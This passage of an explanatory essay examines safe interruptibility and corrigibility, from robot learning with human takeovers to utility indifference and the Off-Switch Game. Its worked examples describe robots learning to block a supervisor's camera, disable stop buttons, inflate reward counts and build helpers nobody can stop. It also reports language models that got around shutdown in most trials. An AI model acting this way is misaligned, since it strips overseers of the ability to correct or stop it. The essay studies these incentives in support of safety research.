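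The choice of target matters because these takeovers usually help. Suppose the robot's current policy frees a jammed part 20% of the time, and a person takes over on half of all jams and always frees the part. If the robot counts the person's successes as its own, it estimates a 60% chance of finishing the task after a jam. A slower method that never jams but works only half the time would score lower, so training would favor jamming the part and waiting for help. With HIL-SERL's target, the estimate after a jam is the robot's own 20%. It rises only as the robot learns to free parts itself, and the person's corrections are useful data for learning this.

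The 2016 theorems don't cover HIL-SERL, which uses neural networks and has no rising θ. HIL-SERL also never deliberately ignores a takeover from the SpaceMouse, so if a person takes over at every jam, the network has to extrapolate what the robot's own policy would have achieved.

Researchers were still using this design in 2026. *ReF-HIL* (2026) trains a robot arm on five tasks, starting each with 20 successful demonstrations and continuing with SpaceMouse corrections. It compares its method with HIL-SERL and other methods, measuring both how much people intervene and how often the robot succeeds alone. In some tests, the finished policies run without intervention, which is close to how a policy is evaluated under the 2016 definition.

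### Interventions as a signal

A takeover also shows that a person thought the robot was about to do something wrong. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, used this information to automate the person's job. A person oversaw an agent playing Atari games for four hours, and a second program learned to imitate the person's decisions about when to intervene. When the catastrophes were simple, this method prevented all of them without affecting the agent's learning. An ordinary reinforcement learning baseline failed because its network lost what it had learned earlier as it trained on new data. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their implementation wouldn't scale to harder environments because it would need too much human labour.

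*UniIntervene++* has a separate intervention agent decide when to take over, what to do and when to return control. This agent keeps learning alongside the robot's policy, and a person can still step in if needed. The 2016 proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa don't cover an interrupter that learns.

In these two systems, the program that learns from interventions is the one that intervenes. In *RLIF* (2023), the robot's own policy learns from them. The reward comes from the expert's decisions about when to intervene, so the designers don't need to write a reward function for the task. The robot receives a negative reward when an intervention begins, and an off-policy algorithm propagates this penalty back to earlier actions.

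This method can work with a person who recognises trouble but isn't good at driving the robot out of it, because the reward depends on when the person steps in, not on what they do next. It also makes avoiding intervention the robot's explicit goal, as Pronovost and colleagues did with their emergency-stop penalty.

RLIF and HIL-SERL both build on the RLPD algorithm, and RLIF uses it without modification. A robot trained with RLIF learns to avoid human takeovers because its reward penalizes them, while HIL-SERL's reward does not.

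### Whether roboticists took the idea from the 2016 paper

Luo and colleagues do not mention Orseau and Armstrong in their review of earlier work on robot learning. They chose RLPD because it is sample-efficient and can use prior data, not because it would keep the robot from resisting a takeover. *UniIntervene++* traces the practice of gathering data through human guidance to imitation learning, starting with DAgger, in which an expert says what to do in the states the learner reaches. DAgger's successor, HG-DAgger, lets the supervisor decide when to take over. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) cites Saunders and colleagues.

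A missing citation is weak evidence of a lack of influence, since ideas can spread without one. But these researchers had practical reasons to learn off-policy, and Smart and Kaelbling had already explained why it works when a person is driving the robot. Conrad and colleagues did build on the 2016 interruption scheme in their drone study, so the paper has had some influence on robotics. HIL-SERL doesn't need that scheme, so the 2016 formulation didn't make its success possible.

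### Needing no correction and preventing it

All of these researchers want robots that need less correction over time. A robot can get fewer corrections by doing the task better, but also by making corrections harder to give.

Suppose a robot fits parts while a person watches through a camera and takes over whenever they see a mistake. The robot can work carefully, work carelessly, or work carelessly with its arm blocking the camera. One designer gives it a reward of −1 for each takeover. Another gives it a reward of 1 for each part fitted correctly and uses off-policy learning to estimate how well it would do without takeovers.

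| Behaviour | Mistakes | Takeovers | Average takeover penalty | Average task reward if nobody intervened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless, in view | 40% | 40% | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Careful, in view | 10% | 10% | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Careless, camera blocked | 40% | 0% | 0 | 0.6 |

The robot with the takeover penalty does best by blocking the camera, while the one with the task reward gains nothing from blocking it and does best by working carefully. The second robot can learn this only if the person sometimes lets it make a mistake without taking over.

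If the robot could not block the camera or otherwise affect whether the person notices a mistake, the penalty would also lead it to work carefully. A robot arm on a laboratory bench may be roughly in that position. The penalty becomes riskier as the robot gains more ways to influence the person or the controls.

Ignoring takeovers also has a drawback, because a takeover may be the only sign that the reward is wrong. Orseau and Armstrong assume a correct reward function, but RLIF is for tasks that don't have one. HIL-SERL's reward comes from a trained classifier, which can make mistakes. If it accepts a half-inserted part, the robot can learn to leave parts half inserted, even if a person often takes over to push them in properly. The corrections show the robot another way to earn the reward, but they don't lower the reward for the half-inserted part.

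## Whether safe interruptibility is a form of corrigibility

Corrigibility concerns situations where operators need to change an agent's reward or switch the agent off, such as when a robot's reward function counts half-inserted parts as successes. Soares and colleagues think programmers are very unlikely to specify an advanced agent's goals perfectly on the first try. Orseau and Armstrong assume a correct reward function, so they leave out the kind of mistake that corrigibility is supposed to let operators fix.

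### The conditions from 2015

Soares and colleagues list four conditions that a corrigible agent must meet at a minimum:

1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports that they are broken.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

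A safely interruptible Q-learner tolerates temporary stops but does nothing to assist them. The theorem doesn't cover changes to the reward function. It also doesn't cover permanent shutdown, because it requires the learner to keep trying every action.

The learner gains nothing by deceiving a person who is deciding whether to press the button, but it may deceive people for other reasons. Suppose a robot's reward comes from a supervisor's count of delivered boxes, and the robot can inflate the count. A robot following the optimal policy would inflate it, and a safely interruptible agent has to learn that policy.

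The robot won't repair a broken button either. In the warehouse, going out at once is worth 9.47. If the repair takes one step and earns nothing, repairing the button first reduces that value to 0.9 × 9.47 ≈ 8.53.

Creating new systems causes a worse problem. Suppose the robot can build a helper, and people stop the helper on half of its trips. Those stops are part of the first robot's environment, as Adam's braking was for Bob's car, because they aren't the first robot's own actions. The robot's data correctly shows that a helper with a stop button delivers half as many boxes as a helper without one. If the robot earns reward for the helper's boxes, it will learn to build helpers that nobody can stop.

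### Changing the goal and changing the policy

The main earlier approach was utility indifference. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at any hint of defection. The AI could respond by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. If the AI were indifferent to being destroyed, it would have no reason to do so.

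Soares and colleagues test the idea on an agent that acts, observes whether anyone has pressed its shutdown button, and acts again. They want a utility function with five properties. It should give the agent a reason to shut down after a press, but no reason to prevent a press or to cause one. It should ensure that any successors the agent builds also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, the agent should pursue its normal goal.

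Soares and colleagues' agent receives its normal utility if nobody presses the shutdown button. If someone does, it receives a shutdown utility plus the compensation from Armstrong's 2015 formula, which makes its expected total the same either way. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will shut down after a press and won't accept even a small loss of utility to change the probability of one. Until it sees whether the button was pressed, it behaves exactly like an agent with the normal goal that believes nobody will press it. Orseau and Armstrong's aim is very similar. They want an agent that acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again.

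But the compensation also gives the agent an incentive to cause the button to be pressed when the outcome is bad. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. An unpressed button then always means heads, so the agent expects 10 without a press. The compensation also brings its total to 10 after a press, so building the arm is worth 10.

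A safely interruptible Q-learner doesn't make this mistake. It values the state "tails, button pressed" at 0, the reward it could earn if it carried on from there. Building the arm is therefore worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, the same as watching, and if building it reduces the reward at all, watching is better. Soares and colleagues had suggested that counterfactual reasoning might solve the problem, and Q-learning does something like this when it estimates what the agent would earn if the stop had no effect.

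| Requirement | Utility indifference | Safely interruptible Q-learner |
|---|---|---|
| Has a reason to shut down after a press | Yes | No, the interruption policy overrides it |
| Has no reason to prevent a press | No, it may block presses that follow good news | Yes, if stops count as its own actions |
| Has no reason to cause a press | No, it may cause presses after bad news | Yes, if stops count as its own actions |
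| Builds only successors that obey | No | No |
| Otherwise pursues the normal goal | Yes | Yes, in the limit |

MIRI called the 2016 paper "a new angle of attack on the problem of corrigibility". MIRI distinguished interruptibility, where programmers want to change an agent's policy by intervening in its everyday activities, from utility indifference, where they want to change its final goals. In MIRI's view, each formalises a different part of corrigibility.

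The distinction is accurate, but when the agent's goal is wrong, changing the goal is more useful than temporarily changing the policy, because it can correct the mistake. An interruption only suspends the mistake's effects, and the agent goes back to pursuing the same reward when the interruption ends.

### A robot that can disable its button

Suppose that while the warehouse robot is inside, it can also spend a step disabling the stop button, for no reward. The button works at the start of each training run and, once disabled, stays disabled until the run ends. The runs are long enough that their endings don't affect the values. As before, carrying a box earns 2, and a person stops the robot on half of its trips.

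With the button still working, Q-learning arrives at these values for the robot's actions inside:

| Action | Stops recorded as the robot's own actions | Stops recorded as part of the task |
|---|---|---|
| Sort | 9.13 | 8.27 |
| Go out | 9.47 | 7.81 |
| Disable the button | 8.53 | 8.53 |

How stops are recorded changes only the value of leaving the button alone. Disabling the button is worth 8.53 either way, because the robot spends one step on it and then makes trips that nobody interrupts. If stops count as the robot's own actions, trips are worth 9.47 whether or not the button works, so disabling it wastes a step. If stops count as part of the task, carrying earns only 1 on average while the button works, so disabling it becomes the best action.

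When stops count as the robot's own actions, its behaviour supports calling the theorem a result about corrigibility. The robot learns only from reward, and every stop reduces its reward. It has found the stop button and tried disabling it while exploring, yet it learns to leave the button alone. An agent trained by reward therefore doesn't inevitably learn to resist interruption.

The designers also didn't have to list and penalize each way of disabling a button. Soares and colleagues reject this approach because it gives an agent a reason to search for a method the designers forgot. A safely interruptible robot has no such reason, since avoiding stops wouldn't raise its estimated reward.

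The case against calling this corrigibility is that the robot hasn't learned to accept stops. It leaves the button alone because its Q-values don't include the reward it loses when stopped. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes a dog that would rather eat something it has found but drops it when asked, and explains this by distinguishing unconditional preferences from conditional ones. The robot has no conditional preference for stopping when asked. After a person presses the button outside, its Q-value for carrying is still higher than its Q-value for stopping (10.53 to 8.53), and only the override makes it stop.

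Soares and colleagues warn against building a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot". The robot fits this description only in part, because it ranks continuing above stopping but doesn't rank disabling the button above leaving it alone.

An agent that doesn't take interruptions into account can't prepare for them. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of an agent whose operators interrupt it for an hour every night at 2 a.m. The operators would want it to plan its work so that the break does little harm. A safely interruptible agent has no reason to do this, and could start a delicate job at 1:59. Orseau and Armstrong write that scheduled interruptions may need "a completely different solution".

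The designers can't always choose how a stop reaches the robot. Suppose the button cuts the power to the motors, and the robot can sense this. It is then in a state where no action earns any reward until somebody carries it inside. Q-learning still uses the highest Q-value in that state, but even that value now reflects the reward lost during the stop. The values are the same as if stops were recorded as part of the task, so the robot learns to disable the button. The 2016 guarantee requires a button that acts through the robot's own program, so it doesn't apply to a switch that cuts the power.

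The guarantee also requires the robot to keep trying every action, including disabling the button, so it will disable the button repeatedly during training, though less and less often.

### The worry about superintelligent agents

Orseau and Armstrong connect their result to an argument by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) summarises Omohundro's version as the claim that even a robot that doesn't care whether it survives must avoid being switched off if that would keep it from achieving its goal. Bostrom claims more generally, in a passage Thorstad quotes, that some intermediate aims raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations. Self-preservation is the usual example of such an aim.

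Orseau and Armstrong offer the universal agent from Theorem 18 as a counterexample. They conclude that it "will not try to prevent" an operator from repeatedly forcing it to follow a worse policy.

This refutes the claim that every sufficiently capable agent trained by reward will resist interruption. But Omohundro's argument concerns an agent that foresees what it would lose by being shut down, and the universal agent doesn't. Its models predict what will follow its actions but not that somebody else will choose those actions, because the interruption scheme is part of the agent and not of the environment. The agent could predict exactly when an operator will press the button and still plan as if the press would have no effect.

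The int-optimal agent correctly accounts for its interruptions, and in the two-state example it stays in s₁ forever to avoid them, as Omohundro and Bostrom would expect. The counterexample therefore shows that a very capable agent can still not resist interruption if it plans with a false assumption about its own future actions.

Thorstad discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley showing that, under six assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent a button press if it prefers the outcomes it predicts without a press to those it predicts with one. The universal agent expects to carry out its plan either way, so a press by itself doesn't change the reward it predicts. An agent that correctly predicted the effect of a press would usually prefer to avoid the press.

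It is unclear how long a capable agent would keep the false assumption in practice. The universal agent can't discover its own program in its surroundings, because it considers only environments that a computer could simulate, and no computer could run the agent itself. A real robot's program, however, is part of the world it learns about. If the robot learned from observation that button presses change what it does, and planned with that knowledge, it would be in the same position as the int-optimal agent.

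*Corrigibility Transformation* similarly objects that the 2016 approach works only if the agent's model of the world leaves out the agent itself and the shutdown signals. This seems right about the agent but too strong about the signals, since the initiation function can depend on anything the agent observes, including a signal from an operator. The model can include the signal, but it has to leave out the signal's effect on the agent's own future actions.

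The theorem about the universal agent is also weaker than Orseau and Armstrong's conclusion about it. The theorem limits only the average loss, so it doesn't rule out a single mistake that permanently disables a button.

Some recent evidence for the worry comes from language models. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. Asking the models to comply reduced this to 0% and 2% for two of them, but only to 72% for the third. The 2016 theorems don't cover this situation, in which the shutdown is a fact about the task that the models can plan around.

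Thorstad doubts that such results show much about catastrophes. He notes that a team at DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining more clearly how to comply. His objection to the older argument differs from Orseau and Armstrong's. He points out that self-preservation may serve one of an agent's goals but conflict with others, such as respecting what people want. This objection would apply even to an agent that predicts its interruptions perfectly.

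### How the Off-Switch Game differs

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 results as "complementary" to their own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask when the optimal policy lets a person switch the agent off, while Orseau and Armstrong ask when switching the agent off doesn't interfere with learning the optimal policy.

In their game, a robot is considering an action but isn't sure what it is worth to a person. It can act at once and bypass the off switch, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows the action's value and chooses rationally, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person will allow the action only if its value is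 10. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working.

This reason holds only if the press carries information. If the person pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to act at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly point out that if the robot treats the person as an ordinary part of the environment, it never does better by waiting than by choosing the better of its other two options.

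The robot also has no reason to wait for the person's decision if it is certain of the action's value and the person sometimes makes mistakes. If the action is worth 2 and the person wrongly stops it one time in ten, waiting is worth only 1.8 on average. The paper's example of an unreliable person is a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car, who shouldn't have access to an off switch.

A safely interruptible Q-learner doesn't depend on the person's judgement in this way. The definition covers every initiation function, so interruptions by a toddler wouldn't change the values the learner eventually reaches, as long as the learner still explored enough. The designers could also restrict who can interrupt it, for example by requiring digitally signed messages.

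The Q-learner's drawback is that it learns nothing about its goal from a sensible interruption. The off-switch robot treats a press of the switch as evidence that its action was a bad idea. The Q-learner must keep its estimate of the interrupted action's value unchanged, which is correct only if its reward function was right. In this respect the off-switch robot is closer to the aim of corrigibility, because a person's objection can change its estimate of whether an action is good. But if designers make the robot too uncertain about what people want, it becomes ineffective.

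### The "big red button"

In June 2016, newspapers and technology sites presented the paper as an emergency stop for dangerous AI. Business Insider's *Google has developed a 'big red button'* reported that the button could interrupt AI and stop it from causing harm. ITPro's *Google's big red button should stop AI becoming too powerful* described it as a "way of stopping robots from ruling humanity". The Christian Science Monitor's *How to stop robots from taking over* used the term "kill switch", but also quoted Orseau's remark to the BBC that the current state of knowledge "doesn't require us to be worried".

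The phrase "big red button" came from the paper's abstract, where an operator presses one to stop a harmful sequence of actions. The Oxford Martin School's *Researchers collaborate with Google DeepMind on artificial intelligence safety* (2016) used more careful wording, describing a way to interrupt learning agents repeatedly without them learning about the interruptions.

El Mhamdi and colleagues called the press description "misleading" in 2017, because installing a kill switch is "no technical challenge". The hard part is training an agent that doesn't learn to avoid the switch. Their complaint is fair. The description is also misleading because Orseau and Armstrong assume the button already exists, and their method requires it to fail sometimes during training, so it would be a poor defence against an AI that was already dangerous.

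None of these researchers called the result trivial or a relabelling of off-policy learning, and neither did MIRI, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, or *Corrigibility Transformation*. That reading is an inference from the texts, mainly from how little the Q-learning proof adds to the earlier convergence theorem. El Mhamdi and colleagues come closest to it when they say that off-policy algorithms are "good candidates" for safe interruptibility and that Q-learning has the property if it explores enough. They offer this as an observation, not a criticism, and build their own definition on the 2016 framework.

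Papers from 2025 and 2026 still cite the result, mostly as background or as a partial solution to improve on. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, credits interruptibility with removing some shutdown incentives, but notes that it doesn't ensure honesty or make successors corrigible. His own design gives the agent separate objectives, with obedience ranked above the task. *Corrigibility Transformation* contrasts the 2016 paper's corrigible policy with its own aim of a corrigible reward function. Thorstad lists the paper among formal work that people use to argue that shutdown need not be difficult. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal article, cites it as part of the engineering research on systems that resist being stopped, and concludes that this research hasn't produced a robust solution. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*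 uses "interruptibility" more broadly, to mean that operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent can't tamper with the means of doing so. A Q-learner can be safely interruptible in the 2016 sense without meeting that standard, because its button sometimes fails by design and nothing prevents the agent from disabling the button while exploring.
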